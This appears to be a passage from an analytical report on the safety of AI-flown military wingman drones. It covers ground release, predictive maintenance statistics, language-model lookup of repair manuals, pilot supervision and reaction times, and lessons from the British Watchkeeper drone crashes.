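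Weapons add a hazard that the 2026 exercises barely tested. At Creech in July, airmen refuelled YFQ-44As and loaded inert AIM-120 missiles, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Conducts ACE Exercise with CCAs at Creech AFB* (2026). This is good practice for lifting and connecting missiles, but it does not test whether crews keep people out of the line of fire, or what they do when a live missile fails to launch and the aircraft returns with it under the wing.

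An uncrewed wingman that loses its link has to fly home on a stored route, which must be correct for landing and taxiing as well as for the flight. If the operator loaded the route before the runway in use changed, the jet could land towards departing fighters. After landing, nobody can order it to clear the runway, so it should do that by itself, stop, shut down its engine and signal that it is safe to approach. Ground crews need to rehearse this procedure, because otherwise they could have to approach a running jet that nobody controls.

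Separate bases would keep uncrewed wingmen away from crewed jets on the ground, but only where the Air Force has bases to spare. On a shared airfield, one bad take-off can kill many people. In January 2015 a Greek F-16 took off from Los Llanos in Spain in the wrong configuration and crashed into the flight line, where crews were preparing other aircraft. Both crew members and nine people on the ground died. Having two people aboard did not prevent the mistake, and software that blocks a take-off when a setting is wrong may well be safer than a person with a checklist.

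### The April exercise at Edwards

The only detailed public account of front-line airmen preparing an uncrewed American wingman comes from the week of 5 April 2026. A YFQ-44A flew to Edwards from Anduril's test site in southern California, and the Experimental Operations Unit took over the aircraft for daily sorties from a simulated forward base. Anduril's staff, who had previously done this work, "handed off operations entirely to the Air Force crew", according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Anduril’s YFQ-44A Completes First Experimental Testing with Air Force Operators*.

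The operators' laptop was part of Menace-T, Anduril's portable command and communications equipment. They also used the laptop to download data and run checks after landing, according to The War Zone's *YFQ-44 Fury Fighter Drone Wraps Contested Operations Test*. Airmen loaded inert AIM-120 missiles. Anduril's Mark Shushnar said the company's early focus on autonomy had let the unit operate and maintain the jet "with minimal testing".

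The exercise is decent evidence that airmen who are not engineers can run the whole cycle, but weaker evidence that a small team can do so far from help, because the 412th Test Wing, the Air Force's main flight-test organisation, provided infrastructure and changes to airfield operations, and Anduril's technicians helped with maintenance. None of the accounts gives the number of sorties or mentions any loading errors. Even ten sorties without a loading error would be statistically consistent with an error rate as high as about one sortie in four.

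The unit repeated the exercise at Creech from 20 to 24 July with both aircraft types, and military operators led the work on the ground and in the air, according to The War Zone's *Fury loyal wingman arrives at Creech AFB for agile combat deployment trials* (2026). Operating two types at one base is a harder test because crews can mix up procedures, parts and files. The Air Force has not published the results.

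Helfrich defended the April exercise by arguing that an "85% solution" in service is better than a perfect one that never arrives. That argument makes sense for tactics, which crews can improve as they go, but much less for releasing an aircraft, because one missing file can destroy it.

### Small teams and long shifts

The Air Force wants wingmen to fly from many small airstrips, so that an enemy can't destroy the fleet by hitting a few large bases. These strips have few people and little equipment. Major General Joseph Kunkel, who has led the Air Force's force design work, said a fundamental requirement is that CCAs run for hundreds of hours without significant hands-on maintenance, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Needs to Work Now on How to Sustain CCAs*. He also wants different types to share engines, controls, actuators and tyres. General Atomics has built portable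 kits of spare parts for its Reaper drones and hopes that crews will seldom have to open the new jet's panels, according to a speaker in Air & Space Forces Association's *CCA Logistics*.

Opening fewer panels reduces some risks, because each time a mechanic opens one, they could leave a tool inside or a connector loose. Shared parts also mean fewer procedures to learn. But ground crews load software, fuel and weapons before every sortie however reliable the jet is, and each person does more of this work when the crew is smaller.

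Lieutenant Colonel Jensen pointed out that an autonomous jet needs no crew rest, but the people who prepare it between flights do. Suppose four wingmen each fly three sorties a day, and each turnaround takes four people two hours. The crew would have 96 hours of work a day, enough for eight people on 12-hour shifts without a break. Five people would each have to work more than 19 hours, a strain that one jet could not have produced in one week at Edwards. In a 1997 laboratory experiment, the sleep researchers Drew Dawson and Kathryn Reid found that people who had been awake for 17 hours did a hand-eye coordination task about as badly as people with a blood alcohol level of 0.05%, the legal driving limit in much of Europe.

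Fatigue also weakens supervision, which depends on an alert and independent check by a second qualified person. If 150 wingmen each fly 200 hours a year in two-hour sorties, crews will make 15,000 releases a year. If they make a serious loading mistake once in 1,000 releases, that is 15 mistakes a year. An inspector who catches nine in ten will miss one or two. An inspector who is exhausted, or who reads from the same outdated sheet as the loader, might catch only half and miss seven or eight.

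The Air Force has not settled who will do this work. Jensen said that the new "autonomous fighter squadrons" were starting without the usual job specialties and did not yet know whether they could use existing ones. Broadly trained airmen suit a small base, but the squadron still needs someone who knows enough about each system to recognise a bad load. That specialist could work at a main base and approve the release from there after the jet sends its list of files, weights and test results. The safest rule would ground any jet without that approval, but a commander who has lost the link and expects an attack will want an exception. The programme should decide in peacetime which checks the commander may skip.

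A remote specialist working from files can't see a leak or a cracked panel, so the maintainer would still have to find those on the walk-round. Panels are rarely opened, and while they are closed, only the jet's own sensors could detect wear underneath.

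## Using AI to decide when an aircraft needs repair

Air forces already use software on crewed aircraft to judge from sensor readings whether parts are still sound. In predictive maintenance, mechanics change a part when the data suggest it will soon fail, instead of waiting for it to break or replacing it on a fixed schedule. The US military has also begun testing programs that help mechanics find repair instructions.

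How much proof the software needs depends on what mechanics stop doing once they have it.

| Use | If the software is wrong | Proof it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a warning, while every scheduled inspection continues | A false alarm wastes hours. An inspector can still find a missed fault | Enough real alerts that mechanics keep acting on them |
| Removes or delays an inspection | Nobody looks, so a missed fault can grow until the part fails | The aircraft is at least as safe as it was with the inspection |
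| Finds or drafts repair instructions | A mechanic may do the wrong job on a sound aircraft | A qualified person compares each answer with the approved page |

### From vibration to work order

Cruce and Lewis (2010), in *Aeronautical Design Standard 79-A Handbook for Conditioned Based Maintenance Systems*, describe how the US Army turns sensor data into repairs on its helicopters. For a worn gearbox, the steps are roughly these:

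1. A sensor on the gearbox records its vibration in flight.
2. A program reduces the recording to a few numbers, or features, such as the strength of the vibration at the frequency a pitted bearing produces.
3. The program projects the trend forward to estimate how many flight hours the part has left.
4. Thresholds sort the part into a colour. Green needs no action, yellow means watch it, orange means repair it at a convenient time, and red grounds the aircraft.
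5. A maintenance controller issues a work order, and a mechanic opens the gearbox.

Suppose a shaft vibrates at 3.2 inches per second, the reading rises by 0.06 every flight hour and the limit is 5.0. The shaft will reach the limit in 30 flight hours. If the wear speeds up and the reading rises twice as fast, the shaft will reach the limit in only 15, and a crew that planned the repair for hour 25 would fly 10 hours too long.

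The threshold can also be wrong. Wade and Wilson (2017), who work for the Army's airworthiness authority, note in *Applying Machine Learning-Based Diagnostic Functions to Rotorcraft Safety* that fixed limits often give the wrong result for a part because each aircraft has its own peculiarities.

Software can also estimate fatigue, the gradual damage that repeated loads do to metal, by recognising each manoeuvre in the flight data and adding up the effects. The calculation uses the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, so if a wingman's computer has too low a figure for the aircraft's weight, the maintenance software could underestimate the fatigue in the wings.

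### Permission to skip an inspection

Maintenance credit is formal permission to rely on monitoring in place of a scheduled inspection or overhaul. Until an airworthiness authority grants it, the software only adds warnings. The Army will not let credit raise the risk it accepted when it approved the aircraft. For a part such as a gearbox, Cruce and Lewis list these conditions:

- Engineers generally take apart at least five examples to confirm that the readings match the real wear.
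- The monitor correctly detects at least three cases of each credible way the part can fail. Engineers may damage parts on purpose and test them, because waiting for natural faults can take years.
- A detectable fault must not turn into a failure within two downloads of data.
- Until the monitor has met the full requirements, the time between overhauls may at most double.

Three detections are weak evidence, because a monitor that caught only 37% of faults would still catch three out of three about one time in 20. The Army would need 29 detections in a row to show with 95% confidence, from the count alone, that a monitor catches at least 90% of faults. Its engineers rely on the size of the signal instead, and with three examples they look for faults that move the reading at least three standard deviations (a measure of normal scatter) from its average. This is a reasonable shortcut as long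 as faults in service resemble the ones engineers made in the laboratory.

The U.S. Army's *ADS-79D-HDBK, Aeronautical Design Standard* (2013), a later edition of the handbook, also covers uncrewed aircraft. It does not bind the Air Force, but a wingman programme could use it as a model.

The Army also insists that a helicopter may fly with a broken monitoring system. That is sensible while the system only adds warnings. Once the system has replaced an inspection, a broken monitor means that nobody is checking the part, and the maintainer who signs the release may not realise it. Civil guidance handles this better. The FAA's *Operational Authorization of Integrated Aircraft Health Management Systems* (2022) tells airlines to be ready to return to the manual task when data are missing. It also bars them from using monitoring in place of a required inspection item, which a separate inspector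 has to check. Any decision based on the data that an aircraft is fit to fly must be made by a certificated mechanic. Operators also have to report faults that the system missed and alarms that a workshop could not confirm.

Maintenance credit is harder to earn for learned functions because faults are scarce. Wade and Wilson had more than 600 helicopter gearboxes whose condition engineers had confirmed, of which more than 40 were faulty. They used 60% of the data to train models and 20% for a preliminary check, and reserved the last 20% for a final test of a single model. After they trained 6,000 models, the rankings of the best ones changed between training and the preliminary check slightly more than they would have in a random shuffle, probably because the models had memorised their training examples. If the faults were split in the same proportions as the data, the final test would include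 about eight, and a model that detected all eight could still have a true detection rate as low as 69%.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a fleet flies 1,000 sorties, and on five of them a monitored part has a real fault. The monitor detects 90% of faults and raises a false alarm on 5% of healthy sorties:

real alerts = 5 × 90% = 4.5

false alerts = 995 × 5% ≈ 50

Mechanics get about 54 alerts, of which four or five are real, and the rest send someone to inspect a healthy jet. The monitor classifies 95% of sorties correctly, but a monitor that never raised an alert would be correct for 99.5% of them.

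Wade and Wilson therefore reject plain accuracy and subtract the false-alarm rate from the detection rate. They take the Army's 2016 edition to require a result above 95%. The monitor in the example scores 85% and would fail, but even a monitor that passes can produce mostly false alerts:

| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Alerts per 1,000 sorties | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 54 | 1 in 12 |
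| 99% | 3% | 35 | 1 in 7 |
| 90% | 0.5% | 9 or 10 | About half |
| 90% | 0.024% | 4 or 5 | 19 in 20 |

The 90% and 5% figures match those given by Cruce and Lewis, but their 5% limit applies when a mechanic removes a part. If it means that at most one in 20 removed parts may be healthy, the monitor has to perform as in the last row, with one false alarm in about 4,200 healthy sorties.

If each alert takes two hours to check, the 54 alerts take 108 hours, and mechanics spend about 100 of those hours on healthy jets. A mechanic's first ten alerts would all be false about 42% of the time. After ten false alerts, it would be reasonable for that mechanic to leave the eleventh until last. *Military Readiness* (2022), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes a Navy test in which a ship's crew did not act on maintenance prompts, partly because some algorithms were wrong.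 After the Navy corrected the algorithms and coached the crew, the crew acted on more of the prompts.

Waiting for a second alert on the next sortie would reduce false alarms. If false alarms were independent, only two or three per 1,000 sorties would repeat, and about six in ten confirmed alerts would be real. But a loose sensor gives the same false alarm every time, and waiting uses one of the two downloads the Army allows for catching a fault before it becomes a failure.

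The monitor in the example also misses one fault in every 2,000 sorties. How much that matters depends on the inspection. Suppose a scheduled inspection finds 80% of faults, and the monitor and the inspector make their mistakes independently:

| Check in use | Missed faults per 10,000 sorties |
|---|---|
| Inspection only | 10 |
| Monitor only | 5 |
| Both | 1 |

Replacing the old inspection with the monitor halves the number of missed faults, but leaves five times as many as using both. If the inspection actually finds 95% of faults, however, it misses only 2.5 by itself, so replacing it with the monitor doubles the risk. A programme can't tell which case applies unless it has measured what share of faults its inspections find.

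False alarms make this worse. If they lead mechanics to ignore half the alerts, the number of faults left unrepaired after monitoring rises from 5 to about 28 per 10,000 sorties. An inspector who finds 80% of those faults would leave five or six in the aircraft, but without the inspection all 28 would remain.

An inspector checking a gearbox may also notice a chafed wire beside it, while a monitor detects only the kinds of fault that engineers designed it to detect, and it can miss even those. In one teardown, engineers found corrosion and extensive pitting in a bearing that its monitor had rated normal for more than a year. Because they had kept the raw vibration recordings, they could analyse them again. A wingman programme should also keep its raw data so that engineers can reanalyse it when a monitor misses a fault.

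### What the US forces have found

By 2022, two decades after the Pentagon first told the services to pursue predictive maintenance, none of them regularly replaced parts because of a forecast, according to GAO. Some Army officials still considered the practice somewhat experimental. The services did report successes:

| Aircraft | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Eight C-5 transports | 84 fewer hours of unscheduled maintenance in under two years, worth $1.2 million |
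| Ten B-1 bombers | $5 million saved in two years |
| H-1 helicopters | An estimated 29 emergency landings avoided |
| F/A-18 fighters and related types | About 80% fewer episodes of pilots suffering from problems such as lack of oxygen |
| Army helicopters | Four serious accidents avoided |

The accidents and emergency landings are the best argument for adding warnings. In one case, sensors on an Apache detected a failing gearbox that might have lasted only a few more hours. The C-5 savings are modest, about ten hours per aircraft. The F/A-18 figure comes from the Navy, and other fixes may have contributed to it. The services generally had no way to measure how much predictive maintenance had helped, and counts of successes do not show how many alerts were false. GAO also cites an airline that claims more than 95% of its prompts are valid. Reaching that percentage in the example above would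 require the false-alarm rate in the last row, unless the airline monitors parts that fail much more often.

Officials from all four services said that mechanics sometimes doubted the predictions or hesitated to work on something that was not broken yet. Even a correct forecast can be useless without spare parts, and the Air Force had none for predictive work on its KC-135 tankers when the auditors visited. A small airstrip with a few wingmen would face the same problem unless planners used the forecasts to send parts ahead.

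The Air Force has since made the Predictive Analytics and Decision Assistant (PANDA) its official system for this work, according to Hardin in *Rapid Sustainment Office's CBM+ artificial intelligence toolkit*. Its engineers use machine learning to look for patterns in records of past failures and for signs in sensor data that a part is declining, according to AFLCMC, the centre that manages Air Force aircraft through their service lives.

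In January 2026, GAO still listed seven of its 16 recommendations as open. Two of these are for the Air Force to set measurable goals for predictive maintenance and to monitor the results. The Air Force had expected to finish setting the goals by December 2025 and the monitoring procedures by June 2026. GAO excluded uncrewed aircraft and the F-35 from the audit, so its evidence applies to uncrewed wingmen only by analogy.

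In October 2026 the Marine Corps chose a company, SteerBridge Strategies, to develop predictive tools, which it plans to evaluate at a base in Arizona, according to the Greek news site Madata. In April Lieutenant General William Swan had mentioned nearly 90% accuracy as a benchmark for such tools. That figure is a goal rather than a result, and it is a poor goal if accuracy means the share of correct classifications, because a monitor that never raised an alert could exceed 90% when faults are rare.

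### Language models and the repair manual

Mechanics spend 20% to 40% of their time looking for information, and some start a job without reading the full manual, according to studies cited in *Reducing Technician Search Burden* (Ha, Islam and colleagues, 2026). A tool that finds the right page in seconds could therefore make repairs safer as well as faster.

The US Air Force is trying several such tools on its technical orders, the approved manuals for military equipment. In June 2026, airmen at Joint Base Lewis-McChord tested COACH, a program that shows the steps of a task on a tablet along with the relevant orders and warnings. They used it on a maintenance stand, not an aircraft, and an Air Force manager described the work as "extremely early", according to EIN Presswire's *62d MXS AGE tests maintenance optimization project*. Students at Air University developed ARMORY, which lets mechanics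 search short repair videos in plain language. Reviewers check each video for accuracy and safety before anyone can share it, and the students do not intend it to replace technical orders, according to Blankenship (2026), *ARMORY improves maintainer knowledge sharing and readiness*. Neither account gives an error rate.

Ha and colleagues built and tested a program that answers questions from the manual of a civil aircraft, the Cessna 172. The program searches images of the manual's 961 pages and passes the five best matches to a language model, GPT-4.1, which writes an answer. Another model wrote 400 test questions, and mechanics and researchers reviewed them.

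| Question about | Right page ranked first | Right page in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures | 74% | 95% |
| Diagrams | 47% | 84% |
| Cautions and safety | 78% | 95% |
| Specifications | 78% | 100% |
| All questions | 69% | 93% |

When the search fails, the language model may answer anyway, without flagging the failure. Asked how to remove a radio antenna, the program missed the page with the procedure and found the next one, which had only a drawing. The model wrote a plausible procedure from the drawing, but it left out the manual's first step, turning off the master switch, and put disconnecting the cable before removing the screws. In the manual, the mechanic removes the screws first and then pulls the antenna away to reach the connector.

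The answers scored 87% for similarity in meaning to the correct ones, but this isn't an accuracy rate, because an answer with the wrong torque for a bolt can closely resemble the right one. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, and newer models would probably read the pages better. The choice of model matters a great deal. *Cross-Format Retrieval-Augmented Generation in XR with LLMs for Context-Aware Maintenance Assistance* (2025) tested a maintenance assistant on models that are now outdated, and Llama 3 gave wrong answers 66% of the time in one scenario.

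Air Force mechanics have to work from technical orders, and when an order does not cover the damage, they ask the engineers responsible for that aircraft for written instructions. A language model's answer cannot replace either one. A mechanic can use the model to find a page but must then open the page and follow it, and an engineer has to approve any new procedure the model drafts. The tool should show the page beside the answer, because people tend to stop checking a program that is usually right, as pilots sometimes do with automation.

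COACH's programme manager, Jamie Sparks, gave the example that it would help when a deployed unit's specialist has fallen ill and someone else has to do the job. This could realistically happen in a small wingman detachment, and the stand-in would be the person least likely to notice a missing step. The rule should therefore require a specialist to check any job that could endanger the aircraft, by video link if necessary, before the jet flies.

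## Showing that a pilot can supervise AI aircraft

Once maintainers have released a wingman, its safety depends partly on a fighter pilot who is also flying another jet. Several entries in the rejoin hazard list rely on that pilot to notice that the wingman is closing too fast and order it to break off. An assurance team can count the pilot as a safeguard only if it can prove that this kind of pilot, with this display and this many wingmen, notices trouble and acts in time.

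Each part of the claim limits what the evidence covers. A trial with two wingmen is weak evidence for a squadron that flies four, and results from test pilots, who are used to expecting malfunctions, may not hold for a lieutenant on a first deployment. The team also has to state how often the pilot must succeed. Nine times in ten may be enough where an automatic monitor also guards against the collision, and that rate is far easier to test than one failure per million flight hours. To show a 90% success rate, pilots would have to catch 29 surprise failures in a row, the same number of catches as for the Army's gearbox monitors. Showing 99% would take 299.

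### Workload, awareness and trust

Human factors researchers have names for the main ways a supervisor can fail.

| Quality | Meaning | Common measurement | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload | How much of a person's mental capacity the tasks use up | NASA's Task Load Index, in which people rate a task on six scales such as mental demand and time pressure | The ratings usually come after the flight, from memory |
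| Situation awareness | Knowing what is nearby, what it means and what will happen next | Freeze a simulation, blank the screens and ask the pilot where each aircraft is | Nobody can freeze a real flight |
| Over-reliance | Leaving automation alone when it is wrong | Make it fail without warning and count the failures that pilots miss | After one or two failures, pilots expect more |
| Calibrated trust | Trust that matches how reliable the system is in those conditions | Compare the moments when pilots took over with the moments when they needed to | Someone must know how reliable the system really is |

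A pilot can make two kinds of calibration error, breaking off good approaches and letting bad ones continue. Suppose a wingman makes 100 good approaches and 10 bad ones. A pilot who breaks off nine of the bad ones and one of the good ones has well-calibrated trust. A pilot who breaks off nine of the bad ones and 50 of the good ones is just as safe but gets little use out of the wingman, and will probably stop ordering rejoins. A pilot who breaks off none may score low on every workload scale until the first bad approach.

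The Pentagon has two main standards for this work. MIL-STD-1472H sets design criteria for displays, controls and alerts. MIL-STD-46855A describes the human engineering work a contractor must do, including task and workload analyses and tests with representative users. The airworthiness handbook also has a section on crew systems. None of these documents limits how many aircraft one pilot may supervise, so a programme could meet every criterion for displays and alerts and still have no evidence that a pilot can supervise its aircraft.

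The Pentagon set up a Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation in 2023, according to *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* by Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025). Their Army laboratory is responsible for developing standards for measuring calibrated trust in weapons that use AI. A wingman programme that needs results before those standards are ready will have to choose its own measures and defend them.

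### What the pilot experiments found

Some of the most useful experiments predate AI wingmen. In 2005 the psychologists Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Dervon Chang had 36 licensed pilots fly simulated missions with one drone and then with two, while searching for targets and monitoring for system faults. Spoken alerts helped the pilots monitor for faults and navigate, and an autopilot helped them navigate and search. These results support giving the supervisor less to do, but the aids were reliable and the pilots were not also flying a fighter.

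Hartzler and Scielzo tested a way for people to report their trust during a task instead of afterwards. Task performance became significantly worse as workload rose. This matters for supervising a wingman because a fighter pilot is busiest in situations, such as a fight or a missile warning, when other aircraft also manoeuvre hardest.

Researchers at the Air Force Research Laboratory studied whether one unreliable drone lowers a pilot's trust in the others, which psychologists call the pull-down effect. Thirteen experienced fighter pilots worked with several uncrewed aircraft in a realistic cockpit simulator, according to Nordot's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms*. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* reports that the pilots could tell the reliable aircraft from the unreliable ones, so the effect need not occur among experienced crews. This is encouraging, because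 a pilot who stopped trusting all four wingmen after one mistake would have to watch them all. But telling reliable aircraft from unreliable ones over a whole session is easier than spotting a reliable aircraft's first dangerous mistake.

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, which flew the X-62A dogfights, had a separate strand on trust. One of its contractors, SoarTech, built a method for measuring how much pilots trust dogfighting software and tested a display that shows them how trustworthy the AI is at that moment, according to Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human*.

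*Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation* (Highland, Schnell and colleagues, 2022) describes a study in which nine evaluation pilots flew nine combat scenarios in a real aircraft. In each scenario, an autonomous agent handled the dogfight while the pilot acted as mission manager and monitored the agent. The team recorded the pilots' eye movements, workload and performance. It then estimated trust from how often pilots disconnected the agent, how much they cross-checked it, and how hard they were working. These measures agreed with traditional questionnaires.

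Measuring trust during a live dogfight is an advance, but the measure doesn't show whether the trust is deserved. A pilot who rarely checks the agent may have judged it correctly or may be too busy to look. An assurance team needs to know whether a pilot's trust is appropriate, too high or too low, but Highland and colleagues leave that question for later work.

In *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, which the DARPA programme partly funded, Smith and Schnell (2026) tested an aid that helps pilots divide their attention. Pilots did combat tasks during live manoeuvres while agents appeared to fly the aircraft. With the aid, they performed better, trusted the autonomy more and had a lower workload. This supports using the aid to get more work out of a pilot. For safety, the rise in trust is good only if the agent deserved it. The best test would be to make the agent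 fail and see whether pilots with the aid look up sooner. Both experiments also concern the aircraft the pilot is sitting in, and a pilot who can feel their own jet turn the wrong way cannot feel a wingman do so.

Front-line experience with Auto GCAS, the system that pulls a fighter up before it hits the ground, provides a larger sample. In 2016 a team led by Joseph Lyons of the Air Force Research Laboratory published a survey of 142 Air Force fighter pilots on what made them trust it. Separate interviews with F-16 pilots early in the system's service, led by the engineer Nhut Ho, found that pilots generally accepted and trusted it. This is good evidence that fighter pilots will let software take the controls when it rarely bothers them, but poor evidence that they can supervise software. Nobody supervises Auto GCAS, which takes over when the pilot has failed to act. In a rejoin, the pilot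 has to step in when the software fails.

None of these samples is large. If all thirteen pilots in the simulator had caught one surprise failure each, the true miss rate could still be about 21%. With nine pilots, it could be 28%. A programme can collect more data fairly easily, because simulators are available and a rejoin takes minutes, but it can't get 299 surprises by showing 23 to each of thirteen pilots, who would come to expect them. In 2013 the NASA researcher Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 18 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots handled emergencies consistently when these came in the form familiar from training, but their responses varied greatly when the same emergencies came unexpectedly. A sound trial would therefore use many pilots, hide one or two failures among dozens of normal rejoins, and give the pilots a demanding fight to manage at the same time. The public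 accounts of the October flight in which an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A include no workload figures.

### Ten seconds in a rejoin

Suppose a wingman that should have slowed down is 500 feet from the fighter and closing at 50 feet per second. They will collide in 10 seconds. The left-hand figures below are illustrative, and the right-hand ones come from the FAA's long-standing advice to pilots on avoiding mid-air collisions.

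| Step | Illustrative time | FAA's figure for a pilot avoiding another aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the danger | 3 seconds | 6.1 seconds to see an object, recognise an aircraft and realise that it is on a collision course |
| Decide what to do | 4 seconds | 4 seconds |
| Give the command | 2 seconds, on a tablet | 0.4 seconds, on the pilot's own stick |
| Aircraft responds | 2 seconds | 2 seconds |
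| Total | 11 seconds | 12.5 seconds |

The pilot needs 11 seconds and has only 10, so would act too late. On the FAA's figures, a pilot who takes 6.1 seconds to notice the danger and still has to use a tablet needs about 14 seconds. The pilot therefore can't count as a safeguard against this failure. Without that safeguard, the risk on the Pentagon's software scale rises from serious to high for a rejoin that relies on the pilot alone, and from medium to serious for one that relies on the pilot and a monitor.

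The pilot can also turn the fighter away without commanding the wingman, an option the table leaves out. This saves the time spent on the tablet, and pilots will certainly do it. It cuts the total to about 9.5 seconds on the illustrative figures, which just fits in the time available. The FAA's total of 12.5 seconds already assumes this kind of manoeuvre and still does not fit.

The sum can also be turned round to find how far away the trouble has to start:

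distance needed = minimum separation + closing speed × total time

With a minimum separation of 100 feet, it gives:

| Closing speed | Distance needed at 11 seconds | Distance needed at 14 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 feet per second | 210 ft | 240 ft |
| 25 feet per second | 375 ft | 450 ft |
| 50 feet per second | 650 ft | 800 ft |
| 100 feet per second | 1,200 ft | 1,500 ft |

At 10 feet per second, the limit that Hobbs and colleagues wanted inside 300 feet, the pilot has more than enough time to intervene. But the pilot is most needed when the software has broken that limit, so the team can't rely on it to show that the pilot is a valid safeguard. The team should instead use the highest closing speed that could occur after the software fails, which may be whatever the separate monitor still allows.

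Averages are misleading here as well. Suppose a programme measures its pilots and finds that the whole sequence takes 8 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 2 seconds and a normal distribution. The average is within the 10-second limit, yet about one attempt in six is too slow. For only one attempt in a thousand to be late, the average would have to fall below 4 seconds with the same spread. Real spreads are often wider. In a 2017 experiment on self-driving cars by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, 26 drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds to take back control when the car asked them to. They were in no danger and could take their time, so the long times overstate how long drivers would take in an emergency. But a pilot watching a rejoin may have to spot the problem without being prompted, as those drivers were.

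More wingmen add a further delay. In 2003 the computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich suggested estimating how many robots one person can run by dividing the time a robot works well on its own by the time each interaction takes. If a wingman needs 20 seconds of attention every five minutes, the answer is 15 wingmen. That is an upper limit for productivity, and it is far too high for safety. A pilot with just four such wingmen spends 60 seconds of every 300 attending to any three of them. When the fourth goes wrong, there is a one-in-five chance that the pilot is attending to another. A claim of nine successes in ten fails for that reason alone, even without counting reaction times.

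The remedy is to ask for the pilot's judgement earlier. The wingman could hold at, say, 2,000 feet until the pilot approves the final approach. The pilot can then take half a minute to look around and check that the position is free. After that, an independent monitor has to prevent a collision, and the safety argument should not rely on the pilot's order to break off. The pilot should still be able to give that order, because in some failures it will arrive in time.

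Displays have the largest effect on how long a pilot takes to notice a problem. Major General Cain Baker, who commands the US Army's aviation centre, said in October 2026 that multiple iPads and data feeds in helicopter cockpits were "not where we need to have our pilots", according to Defense Daily's *U.S. Army Aviation Center of Excellence Wants Recon Drones With Multiple Sensors*. Baker wants drones that share information among themselves and move round a threat without reporting every sighting to the cockpit, as the crews of scout helicopters once did. That would cut the pilot's workload but leave the pilot knowing less about what the drones are doing, so a programme should test how quickly pilots can catch up when a drone that has been reporting little suddenly needs their intervention.

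### Five Watchkeeper crashes

Experiments rarely last long enough to show how supervision worsens in service. Britain has unusually detailed records of one case, the Watchkeeper, a half-tonne reconnaissance drone that Thales developed for the British Army. Software flies it, and a crew in a ground station sends it commands. By 2018, five of the 54 aircraft had crashed, according to Forces News' *Military Drone Crashed Into A Tree In Wales, MOD Report Reveals*. Watchkeeper contains no learned functions, so the accidents are evidence about people and automation, not about neural networks.

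| Aircraft | What the automation did | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| WK031, October 2014 | Registered a landing while still in the air and pitched the nose down | Had switched on an override without knowing what it would do if a laser altimeter failed |
| WK006, November 2015 | Crashed on landing after the same override | Did not know what the messages on the screen meant |
| WK042, February 2017 | Flew on false airspeeds from blocked sensors, then stalled | Struggled to understand the system in the last stages |
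| WK043, March 2017 | Switched to a backup computer that was still in standby | Had taken off with two fault codes they believed were normal |
| WK050, June 2018 | Missed its own landing, aborted and climbed away | Cut the engine at 40 feet |

The crew of WK031, a Watchkeeper drone, had taken precautions because of the weather when its software determined that it was on the runway. It was still 10 to 15 feet up, according to FlightGlobal's *Crashed Watchkeeper thought it had landed*. The Register's *Poor software design led to second £1m Army spy drone crash* (2016) explains that Watchkeeper had no wheel switch to confirm a landing because the manufacturer feared that rough airstrips would break one, so the software worked out a landing from height and acceleration. After the WK006 crash, Air Marshal Dick Garwood, then head of the military's safety authority, reported that the flawed logic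 still carried "an undefined safety risk". The crews had switched on an override whose effects depended on that logic, and their training notes did not fully describe it.

The Defence Safety Authority's *Loss of Watchkeeper (WK043) Unmanned Air Vehicle over Cardigan Bay* (2019) gives a rare minute-by-minute record of a remote crew in trouble. Five people were in the ground station: two student pilots, an instructor, a commander and someone keeping the log. The aircraft took off at 10:36. From 10:47 the crew received 21 alerts in nine minutes, about one every 26 seconds, and looked each one up in reference cards with 263 double-sided pages, 143 of which dealt with alerts. Engine speed readings jumped between zero and values the engine could not reach.

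At 10:51 the instructor told the pilots to prepare a distress call, which they sent at 10:55. One pilot had rehearsed the message aloud, and the instructor and the commander thought it had already gone out. The commander left the station to fetch an engineer, and nobody briefed the commander on what had happened in the meantime. Then seven cautions appeared within three seconds, and about a minute later the aircraft rolled into the sea.

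The crew took four minutes to send a distress call, while the time budget allows four seconds for a decision. The comparison is slightly unfair, since a distress call is less urgent than avoiding a collision and the students were on only their second flight in that version of the aircraft. But there were five people in the crew, and they had only one aircraft to fly. The panel found no clear leadership and thought that having both an instructor and a commander had added to the confusion.

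The crew could not have saved the aircraft once it was in trouble. The main flight computer had probably suffered a hardware failure, and control passed to a backup that had never received the order to leave standby. Before take-off, at about 10:11, the ground crew had reported two fault codes, which together meant that the backup had no data link. A pilot replied "Roger", and the instructor said the codes were normal. The maintainers did not use the manual's procedure for these codes. WK043 had flown at least 11 times in the previous six weeks with both codes showing, and each safe return had presumably made them look more harmless.

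The decision that mattered therefore came 25 minutes before take-off, when everyone had plenty of time. A programme that measures only how fast pilots react in the air would have missed it. Trials should also show crews a familiar but dangerous fault on the screen as they accept an aircraft, and record whether anyone refuses to take it.

Two airspeed sensors on the Watchkeeper drone WK042 became blocked in cloud and rain, giving the crew and the software the same false readings. As the software tried to correct the speed, the aircraft pitched up and down with growing force until it stalled at about 2,500 feet, according to the Defence Safety Authority's *Loss of Watchkeeper (WK042) Unmanned Air Vehicle over Cardigan Bay* (2019). The head of the authority called the complexity of flying Watchkeeper disproportionate, comparing its 265 pages of reference cards with the 80 that pilots use for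 the Wildcat, a crewed helicopter. The inquiry recommended that the system show an alert only when the crew needs to know about a hazard or do something. A wingman's display would benefit from the same rule, provided someone checks what it filters out, because one of the two codes involved in the loss of WK043 would have been harmless alone.

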